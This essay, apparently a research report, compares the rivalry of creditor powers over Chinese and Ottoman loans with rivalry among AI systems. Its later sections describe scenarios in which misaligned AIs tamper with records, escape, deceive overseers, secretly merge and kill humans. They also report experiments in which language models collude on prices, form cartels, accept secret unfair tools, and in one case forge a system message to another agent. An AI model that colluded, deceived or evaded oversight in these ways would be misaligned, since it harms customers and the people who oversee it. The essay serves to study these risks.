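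The loan's main security was the salt tax. A Chinese chief inspector and a British associate headed a new inspectorate within the finance ministry. The salt money went into the consortium's banks, and China could withdraw it only with both men's signatures.

### What Yuan did with the money

Sun Yat-sen, the best-known leader of the revolution, tried to stop the loan. His party, the Guomindang, had just won the most seats in China's first national elections, and its parliamentary leader had been murdered in March. Sun warned Addis that the provinces south of the Yangtze would not accept a loan that parliament had not approved, and that Yuan would use the money to stay in power by force. Yuan signed without parliament's approval. In July several southern provinces rebelled, and he defeated them within two months. He later dissolved parliament and in 1915 tried to make himself emperor.

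Chan reports that nationalist and communist historians in China have both condemned the loan as one of the worst crimes of the imperialist powers, because it enabled Yuan to win. The timing supports them, as do the contract's terms, which set aside several million pounds for his administration and for paying off troops. But Yuan commanded the strongest army in China before the loan, so he might have won without it. The foreign officials also could not ensure that money meant for disbanding soldiers would be used that way. According to Chan, the banks had earlier tried to supervise disbandment in Nanjing and failed completely.

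Foreign control was meant to protect the bondholders and, according to the Foreign Office, China's credit, but it did not protect China's parliament. When the French demanded the right to inspect Ottoman accounts in 1910, an Istanbul newspaper objected that inspection was parliament's job. In Beijing, however, the president bypassed parliament with the lenders' help.

### Were the banks or the governments in charge?

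Moazzin attributes the banks' conduct to the risks of lending during a revolution, while Fitzpatrick attributes it to their partnership with foreign ministries. Some of what the banks did fits either account, since a cautious lender would want to supervise a new government's spending, and so would a foreign ministry that wanted influence over that government.

The best evidence comes from cases in which profit and policy conflicted. In December 1911 the banks considered an advance of three million taels to Yuan. Urbig disliked the idea because it might anger the rebels and endanger existing loans and the lives of bank staff, but he agreed to take part if the governments advised it. The banks also accepted Russia and Japan as partners against the judgment of their German member. When the governments cared strongly about an outcome, they usually got it, which supports Fitzpatrick.

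But the banks sometimes led. HSBC asked for exclusive support, which officials were reluctant to give, and bankers were the first to demand most of the conditions on Chinese spending. Moazzin is right that they could have commercial motives for doing so. His argument is weakest for Russia and Japan, whose banks contributed little money and caused a great deal of trouble.

Hirata, in *Britain's Men on the Spot in China* (2012), argues that Chinese politicians had more influence than either view suggests. In this account, the Foreign Office relied heavily on British diplomats and bankers living in China. These diplomats and bankers worried that Yuan's government would collapse, and Chinese politicians could manipulate them to some extent. Working with the British was therefore a rational choice for Yuan.

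The Foreign Office's letter to the Eastern Bank gives Hirata some support. In it, the Foreign Office admitted that the banks had made their first advances to Yuan "without any proper security", because the governments thought it expedient to strengthen him "against the forces of anarchy". Lenders who did not fear his collapse would have demanded security. Yuan's weakness brought him money because the powers would not let him fail, but it did not free him from supervision. It was also an advantage to him personally, and Sun's supporters in the south had good reason to see it differently.

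### What China could still refuse

The final terms were milder than some the lenders had discussed in 1912, but competition from outside the consortium does not explain most of the changes.

| Demand | What became of it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete foreign control of China's finances for several years, from the German bank's agent in Beijing | The German side dropped it in 1912 | The other groups would not support it |
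| Open control of the pledged taxes by foreign experts | China employed the foreigners itself, alongside Chinese officials | Addis feared that open control would provoke uprisings |
| No other lenders until the reorganization loan was complete, which could take five years | A six-month ban in the draft of December 1912, with a preference on some later loans | The finance minister objected, and a full monopoly was hard to enforce |
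| Recognition in the contract of Russian and Japanese claims on Chinese territory | The four original powers resisted it | They did not want to endorse new claims |

Addis's compromise was partly an attempt to make foreign control less visible. He expected a foreign official with the power to refuse payments to provide much the same supervision more quietly. Still, the bankers' fear of popular anger gave Chinese negotiators leverage. Premier Tang Shaoyi had refused the spending controls "with visible outrage" in 1912, and General Huang Xing had called on the public to replace the loan with donations. The donations could not meet the government's need, but the campaign showed the banks how unpopular their terms were.

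Rivalry also helped China when the four original powers kept Russian and Japanese claims out of the contract to protect their own position. Russia continued to press its demands in Mongolia by other means.

Small lenders remained available throughout. The consortium had rejected Austria-Hungary's request to join. The State Department's *Miscellaneous loans* records two loans, totaling £3.2 million, that a group of Austrian banks made to China on April 10, 1913, sixteen days before the Reorganization Loan. The larger carried 6 percent interest, and both fell due by the end of 1917, so they could not replace the Reorganization Loan, which had 47 years to run. That November a British railway company agreed to lend another £3 million for a line north of the Yangtze. The consortium banks had removed industrial loans from their preference clause in December 1912, and members could again pursue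 this business separately.

China could refuse the consortium most easily when it did not need the whole £25 million at once. By October 1913 China was reluctant to borrow from the five groups again, and talks over a supplementary loan failed. China then proposed a currency loan to the United States. Chan notes that when the American government organized a new consortium in 1918, China refused to deal with it for fear of international control over Chinese finances.

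## Would rivalry among AI systems protect humans? The argument and its premises

Some economists and AI researchers think that rivalry among AI systems could protect humans from systems more capable than they are. They prefer a multipolar AI scenario, in which several systems have comparable power and different goals or owners, to one in which a single system outgrows the rest. In a multipolar scenario, humans would be in roughly the position of the Ottoman and Chinese governments, which were weaker than each of several creditor powers but could gain from the rivalry among them.

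### Why powerful AIs might keep to the law

In the 2009 Overcoming Bias blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people were asking for the wrong things from future robots, his term for AIs in general. Most of his students wanted robots to be weak and short-lived, so that humans would keep a higher status. Experts at a workshop he attended would accept very capable robots but thought they had to have the right values.

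Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. Emigrants want a country where others will buy their skills, sell them good things cheaply and leave their property alone. They don't look for a country of weak people or check how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. By the same reasoning, humans should want productive, law-abiding robots while robots are only somewhat more capable than people. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and will live like retirees on what they own.

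Robots would also have disputes with one another and would need law to settle them. If they used the same law with humans, Hanson wrote, humans "could have a long and prosperous future". The robots would not have to care about humans, because a robot that seized a human's property would weaken a rule that also protected its own. Humans could be comfortable even with a tiny share of the world's wealth. If wealth grew a thousandfold and the human share fell to 1 percent, humans would still own ten times as much as they do now.

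But the robots might not apply the same law to humans as to one another. The creditor powers' rules for treating one another equally gave China little protection. AIs could likewise agree to respect one another's property and leave human property out of the agreement. A commenter on Hanson's post added that the law would also have to prevent any one party from centralizing power, which might be possible if AIs were numerous and competed with one another. The law would then depend on that competition continuing.

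### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different kind of multipolar future, which he called comprehensive AI services. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites proposals for funding from the Foresight Institute, summarizes the idea. In this future, each advanced AI system uses limited time and resources to deliver a specialized result for a particular task, such as translating a contract or building a new AI service. A society could therefore automate almost everything, including AI research, without building a single superintelligent agent.

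Hanson's robots own property and have aims of their own. A translation service, by contrast, has no use for money or allies once it has finished the translation, so it has little reason to join other services in a plot against its customers. But customers may prefer agents, because an AI that can run a business for a year is worth more to its owner than one that needs a new instruction for every step. Companies are already building more agentic systems. The essay acknowledges this trend and expresses the hope that developers will surround such systems with specialized tools and checks before they become too powerful.

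The essay also lists the dangers of putting one organization in charge of the most powerful AI. This could make one set of values permanent, and the contest to run the organization would favor ruthless people. One organization would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many competing ones would, so a deceptive system would be more likely to escape notice. Rival states might attack first if they expected the organization to take over the world. The essay concedes that a multipolar world would also have serious dangers, such as more people with access to AI-designed pathogens, and concludes only that such a world deserves more study than it gets. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, goes further and concludes that competition among AIs would probably be safer for humans than rule by one.

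### What has to be true

The full argument, in which humans get both protection and good terms, has five premises:

1. Several AIs have comparable power.
2. They have different goals.
3. Humans can move their business or political support from one AI to another.
4. Humans have something the AIs want.
5. The AIs cannot reach a deal that leaves humans out.

If the AIs merely deterred one another, humans might be safe, as Istanbul was for a long time, but they would have no leverage.

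### Several AIs of comparable power

According to *The Polarity Problem*, whether one AI comes to dominate depends on how fast it gains power and how soon the next one appears, and multipolar outcomes would probably be safer. If every AI doubles its power every d months and the leader is L months ahead of its closest rival, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as powerful as that rival. The table uses the leads in AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which begins with three American companies about a month apart and a Chinese company at least six months behind.

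| Time for an AI's power to double | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |

A lead that hardly matters while progress is slow could be decisive if AIs begin to improve themselves quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that the first superintelligence might use such a lead to disable every competing project. Wu replies that a leader may run into diminishing returns while others catch up, and that turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and the bomb did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. Rivals also have an easier job than the leader, because they only need to be able to resist it.

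Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is less optimistic about how large an advantage a conqueror needs. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) points out that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew the Aztec empire in just over two years. The Spaniards had better technology and diplomacy than their opponents, but not enormously better. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian, and readers objected that disease had helped the conquerors. But the allies matter for the argument about rivalry because the city of Tlaxcala, which joined Cortés against the Aztecs, was using one strong power against another, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with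 their allies and took control of the whole region.

### Different goals

Counting AI systems can exaggerate how many rivals there are. If three companies each run a million copies of their own model, and the copies share that model's goals, there are three rivals rather than three million. Companies also train their models on similar data with similar methods, so even competing models may have much the same goals.

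Wu thinks AIs may all acquire the goal of not being switched off, because developers tend to keep the systems that survive. He takes this as a reason to expect evenly matched competitors and a stalemate. But the shared goal would also give the AIs a common interest against the people who can switch them off. The European powers jointly defended their merchants' privileges in the Ottoman Empire in 1914, even while they were at war with each other.

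Different goals can also make it easier for AIs to reach a deal. Two AIs that both want all of the Earth's land have to fight or compromise, but if one wants only the other planets instead, they have nothing to fight over. Humans gain the most leverage when AIs want the same thing and humans control it.

### Moving business from one AI to another

Humans can switch between AIs only if they can tell which one serves them better, and the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario shows how they might struggle to do so. An American AI called Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The US government has Agent-4 and a competitor, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against humans, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president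 shuts Agent-4 down anyway, so the rival AI helped, though it could not give humans certainty.

Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of governments as an alternative to American AI. The United States responds with a better offer. Countries that allow inspections can share 15 percent of American AI computing power, and close allies get votes on some major decisions. These countries gain from the competition, as the Ottoman treasury sometimes gained from competing banks. But more than a dozen others choose Agent-4, believing this will free them from dependence on the United States. Agent-4 gains control of much of their military technology, partly with their permission and partly by hacking.

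Switching would also be harder if people came to rely heavily on one AI. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, American officials talk for hours every day to a system called Agent-5, and losing it would feel to them like losing both a laptop and a best friend. An AI that is good at persuasion could also win people's support more easily with false promises than with better terms.

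### Something the AIs want

AIs currently need people to run power plants, cool data centers and make chips. Wu estimates that the version of AlphaGo that played in 2016 used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for its human opponent's brain. An AI that depends on so much electricity has a strong reason to keep the cooperation of the people who supply it. Humans also own land and can give or refuse legal permission to use it.

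This leverage would shrink as robots learned to do the same work. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers earn high salaries building robot factories in 2028, but by the end of 2029 only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. Hanson expected something similar, which is why he wanted humans to rely on property instead of skills. But property alone would not replace the lost leverage, because an owner can refuse to sell land only if someone will enforce the refusal, and the AIs would have the power to do so.

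### How AIs might make a deal

AIs with different goals could still do better by cooperating than by fighting. Suppose AI systems A and B are contesting 100 units of resources. A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. On average, A would get 48 units from fighting and B would get 32. Any division that gave A at least 48 units and B at least 32 would be at least as good for both as war. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because A could accept 60 units and then attack B for the rest.

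Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, proposed a way around this. Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get employees to serve the company's interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

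Merging can be described mathematically with utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. If A's function is U_A and B's is U_B, the new AI could maximize

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where w is the weight they agree to give A's goals. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of the resources devoted to its goals, so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. A weight of 0.55 then gives A about 60 units and B about 40. Once the new AI has replaced both of its predecessors, neither is left to break the agreement. Human interests count only if they were already part of A's or B's goals.

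Dai argued in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs that could merge would not need law among themselves, let alone the same law they used with humans. Preserving human legal institutions, as Hanson suggested, would therefore probably be futile. Dai also saw a problem for safety research. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a big competitive advantage, the AIs that humans can control will be at a disadvantage.

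### How hard merging would be

The formula does not always produce a compromise. If each AI valued every unit equally, a weight of 0.55 would give all 100 units to A, and B would refuse to merge. The two would have to agree on a fixed division or draw lots instead.

Readers of Dai's post raised more practical objections. An AI built from a neural network may have no explicit utility function to extract and combine. An AI can copy itself to hidden computers, which makes it easier to break a promise and escape punishment. And two AIs with very different designs may understand each other less well than two people do.

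Dai replied that the AIs might only need to identify the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and that designers can explore a far wider range of minds than evolution has. Some of those minds should be much better at cooperating than humans, and they would tend to outcompete the rest. AIs may also be able to prove their intentions in ways people can't, such as by letting others inspect their code and memory. But an AI that can offer such proof might also be able to fake it.

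A more moderate view is that AIs will get better at cooperating only gradually, and may be just somewhat better at it than people when humans hand over most decisions. Rivalry would then still offer some protection, and AIs that benefit from existing institutions might resist one that tried to overthrow them. People could also use AI to make better agreements. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a hopeful future in which personal AI assistants find and negotiate deals for their owners, and open-source programs that can read one another's code make promises more reliable. Dai expects AIs to use much the same tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, argued in 2022 that humans could not reliably reason about the code and so could not take part in deals between superintelligences. If he is right, humans could be represented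 only by an AI they trusted.

### "Disastrously wrong"

Kokotajlo made a historical argument in a comment under Dai's post, to which his essay on Cortés refers readers, by imagining how each group in history might have seen a better-coordinated one. A tiger that pounces on a human child is baffled when the whole band attacks it, even though the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who raid a farming village are surprised when neighboring villages come after them with professional soldiers, whom thousands of farmers have worked for years to support.

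Kokotajlo's next example was European colonization. European states fought one another constantly, he wrote, but managed to divide much of the world more or less peacefully, and he cited the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion. He pictured a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who says that the laws Europeans use to keep the peace among themselves will protect the tribe too. The prophet predicts that the tribe will register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. Kokotajlo wrote that this prophet "would have been disastrously wrong". He expected AIs to cut humans out in a similar way, even if the AIs had different designs, goals and owners, had orders from their owners to compete, and were fighting one another at the time.

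Both Chinese examples fit, since the powers shared the Boxer indemnity and the privileges that Britain won in the Opium Wars. But China and the Ottoman Empire also signed treaties and relied on the balance of power, which helped keep them independent for decades, though they lost a great deal. Several Native American nations benefited from the rivalry between Britain and France until France lost its mainland North American territory in 1763. They lost their leverage when the rivalry ended, so the prophet's advice might have been reasonable at first but disastrous by his grandchildren's time.

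Kokotajlo himself noted that the Europeans could not make peace with one another, although they coordinated well enough to dominate others. He suggested that more advanced groups may have harder problems to solve. He also speculated, with less confidence, that conflicts between AIs might be fairly peaceful, with the losing AI surrendering quickly and keeping some influence. That would be good for the AIs, but they would then have less need for human allies.

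### The deal in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors first wrote the one in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them. In that ending, Agent-5 belongs to the American company OpenBrain but secretly serves the goals of an earlier AI. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. In early 2028, DeepCent-2 recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do given the chance. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

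For a time, the rivalry between the United States and China helps the AIs on both sides. Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and in Beijing the Chinese AIs say the same about the United States. Each military gives its AI more control to keep up. By the end of 2028, the two countries' factories are making a million robots a month.

In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty. Both countries will replace their systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which will supposedly promote the welfare of Americans, Chinese and everyone else. The two sides design the new AI and its hardware together and replace their old systems in stages while each monitors the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's computers.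 A side could hide a data center, but the new AI would soon be running most of that side's infrastructure and using it to look for the data center.

This solves much of the enforcement problem, because neither side has to trust the other for long. But Consensus-1 really serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It treats humans generously while it builds its strength, and in mid-2030 it kills almost all of them because they are in its way. The AIs' first agreement is the least convincing part of the story, since they make it before Consensus-1 exists to enforce it, when each still has good reason to cheat.

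The 1913 and 1914 settlements over the Baghdad Railway also ended a dangerous rivalry, partly at the Ottoman Empire's expense. But Ottoman ministers knew roughly what they were giving up and could refuse some of it. In *AI 2027*, the humans sign a treaty without knowing what it is for. They are more like the Persians, who had no say in the division of their country in 1907.

### When one AI represents humans

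In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, humans do better because Elara-3 is on their side. After Agent-4 escapes, it works with a Chinese AI called Deep-2. The two control weapons in many countries, but they estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. They offer Elara-3 a deal: they will leave the Earth alone in return for most of outer space. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

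Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, yet they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3, unlike them, cares about the people who would die in one. In human bargaining too, the side with more to lose from a breakdown often has to accept worse terms. Rivalry among AIs helps humans survive in this scenario, but it does not get them a share that matches their side's strength. China's leaders do even worse, because Deep-2 secretly bargains away their power while they believe it represents them.

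Kokotajlo commented that the events seemed too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happened in his group's tabletop exercises. The scenario's main author was unsure whether a greater variety of AIs would help. More companies would make it more likely that at least one AI is aligned with human interests, but also that at least one is not.

### Displacement without a deal

Competition could also push humans aside without any secret agreement. Suppose two companies sell the same product, and one keeps human managers who add 5 percent to its costs. Customers who buy the cheaper product will gradually put the company with human managers out of business, even though the customers are human and many are managers elsewhere. Their freedom to switch gives them leverage over each company, but it also helps remove people from the economy.

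Several AI researchers have described versions of this process. Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that AIs will become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while people lose control over the things they care about. In 2021 Andrew Critch described companies that automate their management and increasingly trade with one another. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to live, although no person or AI has decided that this should happen.

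Jan Kulveit and five colleagues gave the most general account in a 2025 paper on what they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI is plotting against anyone. Similarly, governments that live off oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens.

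One objection is that AIs that truly served their owners would warn them about this and help prevent it. Shareholders and voters do not want to starve, and governments have limited harmful competition before, for instance by banning child labor. But each company or country that slows down alone risks losing to the rest. In *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and the American president refuses because the United States is winning. Agreement among the rivals would have helped humans here, just as the Ottomans would have had to concede less if the six powers had set joint terms for their consent instead of separate ones.

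### How humans differ from debtor states

Debtor states had land, taxes and armies, and their creditors needed them to keep paying. The powers relied on Chinese officials to collect the Boxer indemnity, and they lent to Yuan Shikai partly to keep his government from collapsing. An AI that can produce whatever it needs would lose little if human governments collapsed. Humans would then depend entirely on the AIs' restraint.

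The gap in ability between AIs and humans could also be much wider than the one between creditors and debtors, and it could keep growing. Cavid Bey understood loan contracts as well as the French bankers did, so he could compare their offers with German ones. He also knew that neither group would be a hundred times more capable by the time he needed another loan. Humans might not understand what rival AIs were offering them, or notice when the AIs stopped competing.

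In other respects, humans start from a stronger position than any debtor. The Ottoman government did not create Deutsche Bank, choose its aims or have the power to shut it down. People build AI systems, assign each one to serve particular owners, and can try to give some of them a lasting concern for human welfare. They can also test copies of an AI in thousands of simulated negotiations to see how often it colludes with its rivals before they rely on it in a real one.

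## Do AI systems collude? The experiments

Economists have long tested whether simple pricing programs collude. Since late 2023, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly in simulated markets where the models set prices for competing firms. Collusion here means supposed rivals cooperating in ways that harm a third party, usually the customer. Sellers can collude tacitly, by watching one another and keeping prices high, or agree on a price outright. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed collusion, conflict and failures to coordinate among the main ways groups of AI systems can cause harm.

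### High prices without an agreement

In 2020, Calvano and three colleagues showed that programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices high in a simulated market without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same market, and several later experiments built on their design. Two firms sold similar products that cost $1 each to make, and a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's price for 300 rounds. After every round, each copy saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The copies could not send messages, and Fish and colleagues did not tell them that the competitor was an AI.

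If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation. One version added that a firm usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Under that version, prices averaged $1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. Under the other version, prices were even higher, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's.

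The copies set high prices partly to avoid price wars. They wrote plans for their next moves, and when these plans mentioned price wars, it was nearly always as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced a copy's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It then set a substantially higher price. The copies also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds. This kind of punishment can hold a lenders' cartel together.

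In February 2026 they repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

### Models from different developers

Copies of one model may predict one another easily, so a market with several developers' models might be more competitive. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, using as little step-by-step reasoning as each allowed. In each run, four firms competed for 200 rounds in a market where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times. The table shows firms' profits on a scale from 0 percent (competitive profits) to 100 percent (monopoly profits).

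| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude (Anthropic) | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini (Google) | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT (OpenAI) | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

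The GPT firms earned little because they charged so much that many customers stopped buying, which was no help to the customers.

Mixing models from different developers did not by itself protect customers. Firms in the mixed markets captured an average of 31 percent of the possible gain, compared with 40 percent in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini always opened at $3.00, and a pair of Gemini firms usually kept the market's price high. Only the market with all four models came close to competition, with half of its runs ending near the competitive price. Lee compared seven mixtures, so one or two could look unusual by chance, but the result for the four-model market is the most solid.

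When Gemini and DeepSeek firms shared a market, the DeepSeek firms charged six cents less than the Gemini firms and earned more. The Gemini firms seldom cut their prices in response once the market had settled. Such undercutting might have broken up a human cartel, but here it continued and customers still paid far more than the competitive price.

### What weakens collusion

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that collusion is fragile because real firms differ from one another in more ways than the firms in most experiments. They used an openly available DeepSeek model in the same two-firm market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. Two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10 percent when one agent's only objective was its current profit, and to 7 percent when one agent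 had no access to its rival's past prices.

Both results fit the condition for a cartel of two equal lenders, in which each must value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. A seller that cares only about its current profit doesn't meet this condition, and poor information makes it harder to meet. If a lender notices cheating only with probability ρ, the other must value next year's profit at least 1/(1 + ρ) times as much as this year's, which is two-thirds as much if half of all cheating goes unnoticed.

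Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one helped customers little, since prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level, almost as high as with two versions of equal size. But when Keppo and colleagues paired the language model with a simpler program that learns by trial and error, the two never settled on a stable price, and prices were only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level.

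Adding sellers also weakened collusion, though the effect was probably smaller than in the published figures. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but larger groups of sellers would charge less even without colluding. The last two columns of the table correct for this using the experiment's demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Increase over that price |
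|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged what a monopolist owning all three would charge. Five sellers never settled on a price, so the figure for them is the average of the lowest prices in the last round, which was still well above the competitive level. Collusion got harder as the number of sellers grew, with four taking more than twice as long as three to settle on a price.

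The results also depend on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. Differences in patience reduced the premium to 36 percent, and differences in data reduced it to 42 percent. Both figures are still higher than the DeepSeek pair's premium without those differences. Keppo and colleagues ran each of these conditions only five times.

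Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. It brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost in most conditions, but Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the firms for the damages they could expect to pay worked better, and having a new competitor enter at random worked best. The result for random entry fits the theory that an occasional outside lender weakens a cartel. Entry is also a more practical remedy than a warning, because firms that profit from collusion have little reason to tell their own software to stop.

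### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets, as the French and German railway groups did in the Ottoman Empire in 1914. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by OpenAI models could each make the same two goods, and each had lower costs for a different one. Without exchanging messages, each firm stopped making the good that its rival could make more cheaply. Some specialization would have been efficient, but complete withdrawal left each good with only one seller.

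*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) extended this experiment to newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A written ban did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

### Forming a cartel by chat

Agents that can talk to one another can share their intentions directly instead of inferring them from prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with three AI buyers, three AI sellers and eight rounds of trading. The agents could use a chat channel or stay silent. Their instructions gave them only one goal, to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session", and did not suggest coordination.

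All 13 models, from seven developers, formed cartels in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices, took turns making the profitable trades and urged one another not to undercut. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and scored the agents' conduct for illegality on a ten-point scale. The share of games with a score of at least 7 was:

- 75 percent for xAI's Grok 4
- 71 percent for DeepSeek R1
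- 51 percent for o3 itself
- 47 percent for Mistral Medium 3
- 39 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4
- 19 percent for xAI's Grok 3 Beta, the lowest.

These percentages are rough, because one AI model judged what counted as illegal and the post doesn't mention any check by human readers. The setup also encouraged the agents to focus narrowly on profit, since their instructions said that another system handled risk checks and included no rule about obeying competition law. The models formed cartels when nobody had told them not to, but the experiment did not test whether they would break a rule against doing so.

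In games where sellers could not message one another, some made private deals with buyers instead. One seller arranged its price with a buyer so that the two could undercut everyone else. The o3 judge counted this as collusion too, but a buyer who can win over a single seller may also be able to break up a sellers' cartel.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

A model that would not start a cartel might still join one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a tool that would give them an advantage in two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game. In the other, players competed for apples, but all benefited if someone cleaned the river. The tool gave a player and one chosen partner either a private line to each other or private hints. The offer described it as secret and unfair to the others. Refusing carried no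 penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But their answers depended heavily on the wording, as the table shows.

| Model | Tool | Accepted when described as unfair | Accepted when described neutrally |
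|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Private line | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Private hints | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private line | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private hints | 0% | 49% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A real partner in collusion is unlikely to call its own offer unfair, so the neutral wording is probably the better test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools that were fair and open to every player, so its refusals are not good evidence that it objected to unfairness.

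The instruction to win mattered for some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, though it still always accepted the private line. The eight models with openly available weights answered as before. Some models may also have treated an unfair trick as part of the game, especially in a game about bluffing.

A single model that always refused could block many alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for the hints 97 percent of the time, and Claude always said no, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's proposed alliances went ahead. When alliances did form, their members gained at the other players' expense, but Zeng and Rudzicz tested this effect only with four small models.

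### Do AI models favor one another?

Rival AIs might also cooperate because they care about one another, even when it isn't profitable. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how models from five developers treated other AI agents in seven settings. In one, the model had filled a shared computing queue and had to decide whether to give up places to a newcomer. In another, it could comfort a subordinate agent that had received abusive comments.

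Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own developer better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated its own worse. The average differences were at most 13 percentage points. When a Kimi agent would not give up its places in the queue, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs.

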